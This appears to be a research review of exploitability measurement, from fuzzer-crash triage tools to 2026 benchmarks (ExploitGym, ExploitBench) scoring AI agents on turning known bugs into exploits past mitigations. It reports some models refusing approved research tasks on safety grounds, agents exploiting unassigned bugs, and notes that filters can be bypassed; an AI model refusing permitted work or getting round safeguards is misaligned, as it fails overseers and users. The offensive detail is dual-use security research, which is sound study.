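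Logic flaws often involve no faulty memory access. The program runs as written, but its instructions are wrong, as when a shop's website accepts a negative quantity and pays the customer. A logic mistake can also lead to a memory error. The post on memory corruption describes a 2024 browser bug that began as a failure to limit the number of data types in a program and ended in type confusion. It argues that the same mistake could have happened in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors.

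Memory sanitizers don't check for authentication or configuration faults. A server that skips a password check, or an administrator's page left open to the internet, can work without any invalid memory access, but attackers can still do serious damage through such flaws. *Antiproof* tests for them by checking whether the attacker has gained an ability, such as reading a protected file or getting past a login, instead of relying on a crash.

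Dullien's theory covers many of these flaws, because a weird state need not involve corrupted memory. It fits less well when the design itself is insecure. Dullien requires a security property to be true of the intended program, so a program that correctly implements an insecure design violates none. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) proposes another formal definition, partly because earlier ones were hard to apply consistently, and uses it to model access control failures in Java and attacks that extract secrets by measuring how long a program takes to run.

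### Attempts to calculate exploitability

Matt Miller (2012), in the talk *Modeling the Exploitation and Mitigation of Memory Safety Vulnerabilities*, said analysts had two poor ways to judge whether a bug was dangerous. They could prove it by building an exploit, which took too much work to do for every bug, or they could assume the worst, which ignored mitigations and could overstate the risk. Miller proposed a model to estimate exploitability instead.

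An early version of that model still exists as Microsoft's *exsim*, a simulator from 2008. The user describes the bug, the hardware and software around it, and what the attacker can already do. The simulator then explores every modeled route from that starting point to a goal such as running code. Each step is an exploitation technique whose success depends on conditions with assigned probabilities.

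In one published example, the bug is a stack overflow in Internet Explorer 8 on Windows 7. The simulator gives one route to code execution a probability of about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one in 281 trillion, entirely because the attacker must guess a 48-bit stack canary. All the other conditions have a probability of 1, partly because the example assumes that the attacker can find the program's code in memory. If the attacker could also learn the canary, the same route would be certain to succeed in the model.

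The simulator, *exsim*, is useful for showing which assumption matters, though Microsoft no longer actively develops it and it lacks many newer techniques and mitigations. Its answer also depends on an accurate description of the bug, which a sanitizer report doesn't provide because it omits whether an attacker can control the value written or its destination. CEA-List, a French research institute, has worked on filling this gap with a formal measure of how finely an attacker's input can control a bug's effects.

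*On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, 2026) brings this kind of model closer to current practice. Its graph connects the abilities an attacker can gain with the actions that lead from one to another, and each mitigation blocks some of those connections. If the attacker can still reach the goal, the defense has a gap. The graph includes loops because real attackers often use one bug to learn something that makes the next bug more useful. The researchers released their tools, but they acknowledge that no such model can be complete. The model also mainly tests defenses, so it starts from generic kinds of memory error and doesn't determine what a particular bug in a particular program allows.

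In *Adversarial Logic* (2022), Vanegue tried to prove exploitability from the program itself. The paper builds on incorrectness logic, a method for proving that a program has a bug without raising false alarms, and adds an attacker who runs alongside the program and knows only what it reveals. In the main example, a server holds a secret number from 0 to 255 and tells anyone who guesses whether the guess was too high or too low. The attacker can halve the range each time and find the secret within nine guesses. AddressSanitizer would report nothing, because the server makes no memory error.

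Vanegue proves that every attack the logic finds is real, but the logic may miss others, so failing to find an attack is no evidence of safety here either. The examples are a few lines long and use a toy language without pointers. Vanegue left pointers and the heap to future work, so the 2022 version of the logic can't analyse heap overflows or use-after-free bugs, the kinds whose exploitability it is most important to determine. Vanegue also noted that attacks combining several bugs were beyond the program-analysis frameworks of the time.

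## Program-analysis studies of fuzzer crashes

Researchers were trying to automate the step from crash to exploit long before language models could attempt it. Like Vanegue's logic, their tools could not prove a bug harmless. But the tools worked on real bugs, sometimes more than a thousand at a time, so the results include counts that cannot be derived from theory.

### From patches to exploits

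One early attempt started from a patch instead of a crash. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) generated attack inputs by comparing vulnerable programs with their patched versions. The method worked on five Microsoft programs, using patches from Windows Update. It often took minutes or less, according to the abstract, which CGISecurity (2008) reprinted. Because Microsoft staggered its updates, attackers had time to exploit these patched vulnerabilities (n-days) on machines that had not yet been updated, so Brumley and colleagues concluded that Microsoft should redesign its update system.

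The word "exploit" in the title of *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* overstated the result. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that "exploit" in the paper did not mean a working exploit, and that the paper automated only one of many steps. A reader's review, *Thoughts on Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2009), points out that the method also handled only patches that add a check on the program's input. An input that fails such a check may only crash the old version.

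Brumley also worked on AEG (2011) and Mayhem (2012), which aimed to produce working exploits. Both relied on symbolic execution, in which a tool runs a program with unknowns in place of some input bytes and records the condition on those unknowns at each branch. A solver then looks for bytes that satisfy all the conditions plus an extra one, such as that the program jumps to an address the attacker chose. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2018) note in *FUZE* that this work dealt with stack overflows and format-string bugs, in which a program treats an attacker's text as formatting instructions.

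In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which Mayhem won in 2016, fully automatic systems attacked and defended programs written for the contest, on a small operating system built for it. In the qualifying round, an input that crashed the program counted as a successful attack, but in the final, an attack had to take control of the processor's registers or read secret memory. The programs ran at fixed memory addresses, so attackers did not have to defeat address randomization unless an opponent had added it.

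Shellphish, one of the finalists, built two tools to turn crashes into exploits. PovFuzzer made small changes to a crashing input and observed how the crash changed. Rex used symbolic execution to look for an input that would make the program run the attacker's code.

### Exploits for kernel bugs

An operating-system kernel is a harder target than a command-line program, which often takes all its input at once. A kernel exploit is a series of system calls that depend on one another, and the kernel keeps a lot of internal state between calls.

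Wu and colleagues built FUZE to help analysts exploit use-after-free bugs in the Linux kernel. The tool takes a program that crashes the kernel and uses a fuzzer to find other system calls that touch the freed memory. It then searches for exploitable states with symbolic execution. An analyst still has to put the exploit together.

Wu and colleagues studied 15 vulnerabilities from the previous five years, leaving out bugs that needed special hardware or had no available crash program. They produced exploits for ten of the 15, while five had public exploits of the same strength. Their exploits got past SMEP, a processor feature that stops the kernel from running code in an ordinary program's memory, in all ten cases. They got past SMAP, which stops the kernel from reading or writing that memory, in only three. Address randomization was off in every test.

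One of the five failures was a bug that could occur only on 32-bit systems. Another was a null pointer dereference that the US vulnerability database had wrongly listed as a use after free. Wu and colleagues found no exploit by any means for the other three, and suggest that these bugs may only crash the system or may need a second bug to be exploitable. FUZE could also miss a possible exploit. For one vulnerability, a public exploit got past SMAP without redirecting the kernel's execution, a type of attack that FUZE did not search for.

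Chen, Zou and colleagues (2020) did similar work in *KOOBE* on writes past the end of a heap block. Seven of their 17 bugs had CVE numbers, which identify publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. The other ten came from syzbot, Google's service that continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel. Syzbot had listed 28 reports of this type, but eight had no usable crash program, seven were duplicates, and three dropped out for other reasons.

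The researchers redirected the kernel's execution with 11 of the 17 bugs, only five of which had public exploits. They left the kernel's address randomization, SMEP and SMAP out of scope because attackers usually deal with these defenses after gaining control of execution.

For four of the 11 bugs, KOOBE could not build an exploit from the original crash input alone. It first had to find another input that triggered the same bug but produced a more useful write. In one case, the original input seemed to write a fixed value of little use, but additional system calls let the attacker choose the value.

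Five of the six failures appeared to involve unexploitable bugs. One write ran across the whole of memory, and another landed so far away that the kernel crashed at once. Two others were in infinite loops that hung the kernel. The fifth reached only the unused padding at the end of its own block. Syzbot had reported all five as out-of-bounds writes, one of the more alarming labels. In the sixth case, KOOBE found suitable data to overwrite, but the researchers didn't know enough about that data to build an exploit.

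FUZE and KOOBE both led to exploits for about two-thirds of the bugs they were tested on. These rates don't apply to crashes in general, because the researchers chose two of the most dangerous types of memory error, dropped the bugs they could not reproduce, and left out at least one standard mitigation.

### What a mild report can hide

Most kernel crashes look less serious, and developers can't study each one closely. *Syzbot BoF* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2024) counted 1,479 bugs that syzbot reported between January and August 2024, compared with 530 fixes. Nearly half of the reports are duplicates, according to Yuhang Wu's thesis on kernel fuzzing.

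Crash-sorting tools are meant to help developers choose which crashes to investigate first. Microsoft's !exploitable, a debugger extension released in 2009, rates a crash as exploitable, probably exploitable, probably not exploitable or unknown. It applies fixed rules to the program's state at the moment of the crash. For instance, a write to an invalid address gets a more serious rating than a read near address zero. The tool can rank a thousand crashes quickly, but its ratings are a weak basis for dismissing any of them, because each rating is based only on the crash that the fuzzer recorded.

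In *SyzScope*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2021) measured how misleading such first impressions can be, using syzbot's error labels instead of Microsoft's ratings. They called a bug high-risk if it let an attacker write to memory improperly, influence which function the kernel calls next, or free memory that the kernel should not free. They counted everything else as low-risk, including invalid reads, warnings and general crashes. They started with syzbot's 3,861 reports with low-risk labels and removed those without usable crash programs, those from immature detectors and the duplicates they could identify, which left 1,170 bugs.

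The SyzScope tool spends up to eight hours on each bug. It lets the kernel continue after the first error. For bugs that already have a patch, it also varies the crash input to find other ways of triggering the same flaw. It then uses symbolic execution to check whether an attacker who controls the corrupted memory could make the kernel do something worse.

Of the 1,170 bugs labelled low-risk, 183 (16%) proved high-risk. Of these, 173 allowed an improper write and 42 could be used to redirect the kernel's execution.

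The original label was still a useful indicator of risk. Of the 287 cases labelled as out-of-bounds or use-after-free reads, 137 (48%) proved high-risk, compared with 46 of the 883 (5%) labelled as warnings or general crashes.

One of the invalid reads was in the kernel's network code. Developers took almost four months to fix the bug, and it never received a CVE number, which would have alerted the companies that maintain their own versions of Linux. Zou and colleagues found that the bug also let an attacker write to addresses of their choice, and they built an exploit that redirected the kernel's execution.

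The researchers do not claim that all 183 bugs are exploitable. They picked a few of the bugs that offered control of the execution and demonstrated that control for three. The 183 may also include some duplicates, because the researchers had no patches to help them match reports of unfixed bugs. Without patches, they also could not be sure that a new error came from the same flaw, so they did not vary the crash inputs of the unfixed bugs. Only 11% of the unfixed bugs proved high-risk, compared with 18% of the fixed ones, so a full search might have found more.

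*GREBE* (2022) finds that 26 of 60 kernel bugs had greater exploitation potential than the first report suggested. The tool identifies the kernel data structures involved in a crash, then steers a fuzzer towards other code that uses them. The 43% rate is well above SyzScope's, but the sample is small and the studies use different methods and definitions, so the rates are not directly comparable.

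Zhenpeng Lin, who worked on GREBE, describes how a wrong label can leave an exploitable bug unpatched. According to *Towards Understanding and Reducing Exploitability of Linux Kernel Bugs* (Lin, 2023), one bug was in Linux for more than six years before developers fixed it as a minor fault. Distributors then left it in their own kernels for another year, until further work showed that it could cause an exploitable use-after-free. In a conference talk, *Your Trash Kernel Bug, My Precious 0-day*, Lin presented exploits for seemingly low-risk bugs on CentOS and several systems based on it.

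Ordinary applications have the same problem. In *Evocatio*, Jiang, Gan and colleagues (2022) started with a single crash input for each of 38 bugs in eight open-source programs and searched for further effects of each bug. Their tool records the type of error, whether it was a read or a write, how many bytes it touched, and which object and part of memory it affected. It then works out which input bytes influence these properties and changes those bytes.

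For 19 of the 38 bugs, the search produced a different type of error from the one first reported. The original descriptions of those bugs were therefore incomplete, though the new errors weren't necessarily worse. The researchers also tested 16 patches and found new inputs that bypassed seven of them, including one that still worked on the latest version of the software. A developer who works from one crash input may fix only the effect that input shows.

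Sanitizers contribute to the problem by stopping the program early. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a 2021 bug in sudo, a program that lets Unix users run commands as an administrator. The faulty loop copies one byte at a time, so AddressSanitizer stops it at the first byte past the end of the buffer and reports a one-byte overflow, although an attacker could write many more.

A bug's label appears to affect how quickly developers fix it. In syzbot's records, developers fixed use-after-free writes after an average of 37 days and use-after-free reads after 63. The averages were 29 days for out-of-bounds writes and 89 for out-of-bounds reads. The longest delays came when a fix had to reach other versions of Linux. Syzbot found one use-after-free bug that could give an attacker full control of most Android devices, and kernel developers fixed it in 52 days. The patch took over a year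 to reach Android, and Google realized how serious the bug was only after catching attackers using it.

### Crashes on the systems people run

An attacker can't use a hidden write if the victim's kernel doesn't contain the faulty code. FUZE, KOOBE and SyzScope did not check whether it does. Syzbot mainly tests the upstream kernel, the version developers are working on. But most people run a distribution such as Ubuntu or Fedora, whose makers start from a more stable version and choose their own features.

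Syzbot also runs its tests as root, the account with full control of the machine. Attackers usually exploit the kernel to become root, so a bug that only root can trigger is of little use to them.

A follow-up study, *SyzBridge* (Zou, Hao et al., 2024), ran the crash programs for 230 syzbot bugs on 43 releases of four distributions. For each bug, it tested only releases that were still supported when syzbot found the bug and had not yet received the patch. On average, 19.1% of the crashes could be reproduced on a distribution when the program ran as root, and 0.9% when it ran from an ordinary account.

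The researchers examined 50 of the bugs that had failed or worked only as root, testing each on one release of each distribution. In 120 of these 200 combinations, the change that introduced the bug had never reached the distribution. In another 41, the distribution had left out functions the bug needed. In either case, no change to the input could have caused the crash.

But 20 combinations failed for reasons unrelated to the bug. Sometimes background services were using a resource the crash program needed, or they disrupted the timing of a race condition. Some crash programs tried to open testing devices that an ordinary system doesn't have. Others needed a kernel module, an optional part of the kernel, that the distribution included but had not loaded.

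SyzBridge automatically corrects for these differences and looks for ways to trigger the bug without root access. The table shows how many of the 230 bugs crashed at least one release of each distribution.

| Distribution | Original input, as root | Original input, ordinary user | Adapted input, as root | Adapted input, ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 55 | 2 | 86 | 27 |
| Fedora | 58 | 3 | 77 | 46 |
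| Debian | 33 | 2 | 63 | 21 |
| SUSE | 29 | 1 | 57 | 18 |

After adaptation, an ordinary user could trigger an average of 12% of the bugs on each distribution, about 14 times the original figure. Much of the gain depended on user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives ordinary users administrator-like powers inside an isolated environment. Most modern distributions enable it, but disabling it would block many of these attacks.

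The 183 bugs that SyzScope had reclassified as high-risk did no better at first. Only 39 crashed at least one of the four distributions, and an ordinary user could trigger just two. The researchers then combined the two tools and added bugs that syzbot had labelled as invalid writes from the start, for a total of 282 high-risk bugs. They classed 53 of these (19%) as likely exploitable by an ordinary user on at least one distribution.

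"Likely exploitable" is a prediction, so Zou and colleagues tested it on five of the 53 bugs that had no publicly known exploit, and they exploited all five. One exploit worked on the latest Ubuntu kernel with every mitigation on. For the other four bugs, which already had patches, they turned off address randomization, SMEP and SMAP to save effort. The results are encouraging for the method, but only one of the exploits shows that an attacker could have used the bug against a normally configured machine.

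Before this study, only five of about 5,000 upstream syzbot bugs had real public exploits. Neither human experts nor earlier tools had noticed most of the 53 bugs, which suggests that part of the shortage came from a lack of attention.

A vulnerability that affects a distribution may still be absent from many machines. *KernJC* (2024), a paper on recreating vulnerable systems for testing, found that 48.5% of 66 Linux kernel vulnerabilities required non-default settings. These were recognized vulnerabilities, so the problem isn't confined to unexamined fuzzer crashes.

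The kernel studies give two reasons to distrust a crash count. Most upstream crashes did not occur on the distributions tested, even with adapted inputs, so counting them all overstates what an attacker gains. However, the severity labels understate how serious some of the remaining crashes are. If the original input doesn't trigger a crash on a real system, the bug may be absent or the input may need a small change.

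### Why the tools stayed narrow

Each of these tools worked only on problems its makers had anticipated. FUZE handled use-after-free bugs and KOOBE handled heap writes. *AEM* (2023) describes automatic exploit generation as "template-driven" and instead starts from an exploit that already works on one version of the kernel, then adapts it to others. That saves repeated work, but someone has to supply the first exploit.

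People also had to supply much of the detailed knowledge. Chen and colleagues collected 2,615 kernel data structures that might be worth overwriting, but did not study them all to learn how an attacker could create and use each one. SyzBridge's adaptations required about 4,000 lines of code, with separate parts for each cause of failure that the researchers had found by hand.

Symbolic execution struggles with large programs because the number of possible paths grows too quickly. Jiang and colleagues note that most symbolic execution tools get stuck if a program merely decompresses its input before reaching the bug. They therefore used a fuzzer, although a fuzzer can easily miss an effect that depends on several exact values at once.

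The kernel keeps changing, and the survey *Automating Kernel Vulnerability Discovery and Exploit Generation* (2025) found that researchers often could not reproduce results on other kernel versions, which made papers hard to compare. It described kernel exploitation as still expensive and typically requiring highly skilled people. Much research therefore concentrated on deciding which bugs deserved attention. Lacombe and Bardin (2025), in *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization*, attribute this focus to better tools finding bugs faster than developers could fix them.

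AI agents removed some of these limits from 2025 onwards. An agent doesn't need a separate template for every type of bug, because it can read the source code and change its approach after each attempt. Researchers can also apply the same agent to far more bugs. FUZE and KOOBE together covered 32, while GPT-6 Cyber's Linux exercise covered more than 50 times as many.

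## Benchmarks that start from a known bug and require an exploit

Two benchmarks from May 2026 measure how often an AI agent can turn a known bug into a working exploit. ExploitGym has 898 bugs in many kinds of software, and the agent starts with an input that already triggers the bug. ExploitBench has only 41 bugs, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, but it keeps the engine's defenses on. The agent doesn't have to discover the bug in either benchmark, so the scores mostly reflect exploit development, which CyberGym doesn't measure.

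### An ExploitGym task

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses bugs from three kinds of software. The largest group is 520 bugs in 161 userspace projects, which are ordinary programs and libraries that run outside the operating system's kernel. Most of these bugs come from CyberGym. Another 185 bugs are in V8, and 193 are in the Linux kernel.

The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the bug and a crash input. It does not receive the patch by default. It can experiment on its own copy of the program. A second copy runs on a separate target, which the agent attacks remotely and can reset after a failed attempt. The standard time limit is two hours.

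The target holds a secret, newly generated each time, that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. The agent gets no credit for causing another crash. In the userspace and V8 tasks, the agent has to make the attacked program run code the agent chooses. In the kernel tasks, it has to escape a sandbox and gain kernel privileges.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt every CyberGym program without a sanitizer, which would have halted an exploit at its first memory error. They also left out script interpreters that already let their input run commands, because an agent could have read the secret there without corrupting any memory. The userspace programs still take their input through fuzzing harnesses, as Lee and Brumley point out, so an exploit that works on them may not work on the finished product.

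The 898 bugs come from several sources and are not a random sample of crashes. Some of the kernel bugs come from kernelCTF, a Google program that collects working kernel exploits, and the researchers cut each exploit back to an input that only triggers the bug. The other kernel bugs come from syzbot, and the set includes only syzbot bugs with serious labels. The V8 set includes both fuzzer reports and reports from people. The userspace set includes some bugs found in other ways, such as by reading code. These bugs had no crash inputs, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the inputs and the researchers checked each one by hand.

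To succeed, an agent must read the secret by exploiting the bug it was given. An AI judge reads the record of the attempt to decide whether it did. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human reviewers on 58 attempts. The judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the humans on all 58. The one built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly credited exploits of unrelated bugs in the other two.

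In most runs, a person decided when the two judges disagreed. The runs of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 used only the Claude judge. If that judge made errors at the same rate as in the other runs, it credited Mythos Preview with about five too many successes, which would not change the ranking.

### How many crashes became exploits

The table shows how many bugs each model exploited with the standard mitigations off. Every task starts from a bug that someone has already triggered, so the last column is the rate at which each model turned triggered bugs into exploits.

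| Model | Userspace (520) | V8 (185) | Kernel (193) | Total (898) | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.4% |

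Mythos Preview scored only about nine percentage points higher than Opus 4.6 on CyberGym (83.1% versus 74%). But on ExploitGym's userspace bugs, which mostly come from CyberGym, it built nearly nine times as many exploits as Opus 4.6.

Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder than userspace software. The weaker models' results fit that description, since they exploited almost nothing in V8, but the three strongest models did about equally well on both. Mythos Preview exploited 20.6% of the userspace bugs and 20.5% of the V8 bugs, and both GPT models had slightly higher rates on V8.

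The mix of bugs may explain this. In the V8 set, agents succeeded more often on bugs that people had reported than on ones Google's fuzzers had found. Wang and colleagues suggest that people tend to report bugs with a clear security impact, while fuzzer crashes are often shallow or hard to exploit. If so, a count of fuzzer crashes overstates offensive ability more than a count of human-reported bugs would.

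The kernel was difficult for every model. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 bugs (11.4%), Mythos Preview exploited 12 (6.2%), and no other model exploited more than one. Other processes constantly change the kernel's heap, so an attacker can't easily predict its layout. Many kernel bugs also depend on timing that the attacker only partly controls, and a crash gives the agent little information about what went wrong.

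The runs were fairly cheap. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task, counting failures, or about $260 per bug exploited, compared with about $420 for GPT-5.4 and $1,300 for Opus 4.6. These figures exclude the cost of finding the bugs, producing the crash inputs and setting up the targets.

### Why the rates are too low

ExploitGym estimates that 60–70% of its bugs are exploitable with mitigations off, and no agent can succeed on the rest. If that estimate is right, the 157 bugs that Mythos Preview exploited are 25–29% of the exploitable ones. Agents exploited 239 of the bugs in the experiments, so at least that many are certainly exploitable.

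That total is well above 157 partly because different models succeeded on different bugs. The top two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exploited 56 and 26 bugs respectively that no other model did. An attacker with access to several models could therefore exploit more bugs than the best single model did.

The total also includes longer runs. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%, so the researchers gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 up to six hours. Opus 4.6 had found nearly all its exploits, about 15, within the first half hour. Mythos Preview's count was still rising well after two hours, so a two-hour score understates what it can do, though it is a reasonable measure of Opus 4.6.

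Other agents stopped too early. Opus 4.7 scored lower than the older Opus 4.6 and spent an average of only 14 minutes per task. In the transcripts, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided that a bug was not exploitable and gave up. Some of those judgments may have been right, but a model that gives up quickly will also miss exploits it could have built.

Refusals lowered the scores further. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 declined 23, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off their usual filters for the study. When the researchers turned OpenAI's filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent ran any commands, and the rest never got past early exploration. The published scores therefore measure what the models can do for approved researchers, and an ordinary customer would get much less help without bypassing the filters.

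Besides using outer filters, companies train the models themselves to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results on a set of requests that included building exploit chains and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 2.0% of them even with the outer filters off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for approved security work, completed 95.0%. A low exploit score can therefore reflect trained refusals as much as a lack of skill.

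### Exploits of the wrong bug

Agents often reached the secret by exploiting a different bug from the one they had been assigned. Mythos Preview captured 226 secrets, 157 of them through the assigned bug. GPT-5.5 captured 210, 120 of them through the assigned bug. Counting every captured secret as a converted crash would therefore overstate the conversion rates, at 25.2% for Mythos Preview and 23.4% for GPT-5.5.

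Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw in nearby code while studying the assigned bug. Less often, it concluded that the assigned bug would not lead to an exploit and looked for another by reading the source code or, in a few cases, running its own fuzzer.

The judge is right to exclude these cases from a conversion rate, which should count only exploits of the bug that caused the crash. The larger number is more relevant to offensive uplift, because an attacker can use any bug that works. It also puts the two leading models much closer together, with Mythos Preview 8% ahead of GPT-5.5 instead of 31%. The agent may have already known about some of the other bugs, since the benchmark uses outdated software versions.

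All the agents received the same prompt, but Mythos Preview also received a file of instructions, a small advantage that could have raised its score. Wang and colleagues don't report how much difference the file made.

### With the mitigations on

Wang and colleagues then reran each model's successful tasks with standard defenses on. Userspace programs had address randomization and stack canaries. V8 had address randomization and the heap sandbox, an isolated region of the engine's memory. For the kernel, they randomized its address and restricted user namespaces, the Linux feature that had made many of SyzBridge's bugs reachable from an ordinary account.

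| Model | Userspace | V8 | Kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The other four models had 38 successes between them and lost them all.

With mitigations on, Mythos Preview produced exploits for 45 of the 898 bugs (5.0%) and GPT-5.5 for 21 (2.3%). The mitigations widened the relative gap between the models, since GPT-5.5 had about three-quarters as many exploits as Mythos Preview with them off but fewer than half as many with them on. A model that can barely exploit an undefended program may be of little use against a defended one.

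The percentages are minimums because the researchers reran only the tasks that a model had already solved. An agent might have exploited other bugs on a second attempt, even with the defenses on.

Some of the drop is due to chance rather than the defenses, because agents don't succeed every time, even on a bug they have exploited before. When Mythos Preview exploited a bug on ExploitBench, it typically did so in two runs out of three. It would probably have failed to repeat some of its 157 ExploitGym successes even with the mitigations still off.

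Across all models, the paper counts 37 successes on userspace tasks, 20 on V8 and 12 on the kernel with mitigations on. A bug that two models exploited counts twice in these totals. The number of different bugs exploited must lie between 50 and 69.

The agents got past the defenses with methods that human attackers already use. They defeated address randomization by overwriting only part of an address and guessing the few unknown bits. They escaped V8's sandbox through weak points that researchers had already described publicly. Some used side channels, indirect signals that reveal where the kernel's code is in memory. A mitigation with a well-known bypass is a weaker barrier to a model trained on descriptions of the bypass than to a newcomer who hasn't read about it.

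### A crash that only developers would see

In one V8 task, the crash input was a five-line script that crashed only a debug build, a version with extra internal checks that developers use for testing. On the release build, which people actually run, the script produced an ordinary error message and no sign of a memory error.

GPT-5.4 found another way to trigger the same flaw, and this one did corrupt the release build's behaviour. The model eventually ran its own code and retrieved the secret. Google's fuzzing service reported the bug in October 2025, after the model's training cutoff, so GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have memorized an exploit for it.

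SyzScope and Evocatio had shown that a bug that causes a mild crash can also cause a more serious one. In this case, an agent also built the exploit, but with address randomization and the sandboxes off. GPT-5.4 failed when the researchers turned them back on.

### How ExploitBench grades partial progress

ExploitGym records a failure both for an agent that never understood the bug and for one that gained a powerful primitive but ran out of time. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to distinguish these two cases. It checks for 16 capabilities, grouped into five stages that range from reaching the faulty code to taking control.

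The agent gets a short description of the bug and the patch, but no crash input. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of hours or dollars so that a slow or expensive service would not put a model at a disadvantage. They ran each model three times on each bug and counted a capability if it appeared in any run.

The grader runs tests instead of using an AI judge. To test whether an agent can read memory, for example, it hides a random number and checks whether the agent's program returns it. To show control of the target program, the agent has to redirect it to an address the grader chose at random. The grader repeats each test three times, with a different memory layout each time, and gives credit only if the agent passes all of them.

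In the main runs, agents submitted 429 programs containing a fixed memory address that they had leaked or guessed earlier. None earned credit, because the address was wrong in the next round. Some might have passed a test that ran each program only once.

ExploitBench kept on the defenses that come with V8, including the heap sandbox, address randomization and stack canaries, but it does not include the browser's outer sandbox. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, compares full marks to taking control of a browser tab.

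### Where the models stopped

The table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in the main runs. "Triggered" includes sanitizer reports, plain crashes and other differences between how the vulnerable and patched versions exit.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the bug | Primitive inside V8's sandbox | Access beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
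| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the models except Mythos Preview were publicly available. Lee and Brumley say that publicly available models routinely trigger crashes. That is fair for the stronger ones, but two of the eight triggered crashes on only five or six bugs. Reaching the faulty code was easy because the patch shows where it is.

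Of the public models that had gained a primitive, only GPT-5.5 got past the heap sandbox. It did so on two bugs and redirected the program's execution on one of them. When Lee and Brumley used Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents, GPT-5.5 also ran its own code on that bug, at a cost of $17.80. Codex cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10, so the software around a model can greatly affect an attacker's costs even if it adds few new exploits.

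If a test with these bugs had required only a crash, GPT-5.5 would have scored 27 and Mythos Preview 37, and the models would have looked fairly close. Cheng and colleagues say the pattern matches Anthropic's earlier results on Firefox.

A crash test would also have missed some bugs. Many V8 flaws are in the compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code as a page runs. Errors there can produce incorrect code without an immediate memory error, so they cause neither a crash nor a sanitizer report. The public models gained no primitives from this type of bug. They did best on bugs in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript, where the route from a type confusion to a primitive is shorter and better documented. Mythos Preview's results depended much less on the type of bug.

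Mythos Preview's runs cost an average of $204 each. With three runs for each of the 41 bugs, the total comes to about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each of the 18 bugs it exploited.

### Hints and the figure of 21

The public leaderboard lists Mythos Preview with code execution on 21 bugs instead of 18. The higher figure combines the main runs with a second set, in which the test software reminded the agent to submit something if it had gone 50 turns without doing so, to consolidate its work when it had used three-quarters of its budget, and to continue if it stopped early. The reminders contained no technical clues.

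Mythos Preview exploited 16 bugs in the second set, compared with 18 without the reminders. The combined figure is higher because the two sets did not cover exactly the same bugs, and because six attempts at a bug give an agent more chances than three. The 18 is better for comparing models because the reminders affected other models very differently. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 achieved a primitive inside the sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight, partly because technical errors cut short more of its runs.

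### Whether more time would have helped

Lee and Brumley think weak reasoning, rather than the limit of 300 turns, held the public models back. Failed runs ended at many different points, and most did not use all 300 turns. Lee and Brumley also say that each stage took Mythos Preview about ten times as many turns as the one before. But their averages rise much more slowly, from 63 turns to reach the faulty code to 139 for a first primitive and 206 for access beyond the sandbox. At 206 turns, a run has fewer than 100 left for the final stage, so the limit may well have kept Mythos Preview from completing some exploits.

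Later tests by OpenAI suggest that the limit affects some models more than others. With 300 turns, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse on ExploitBench than GPT-5.6 Sol, despite having special training in exploit development. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, which can lower its score under a fixed limit.

### The same engine, two conversion rates

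ExploitBench and ExploitGym both tested Mythos Preview on V8 with the sandbox on. It exploited 18 of 41 bugs (44%) on ExploitBench but 17 of 185 (9%) on ExploitGym.

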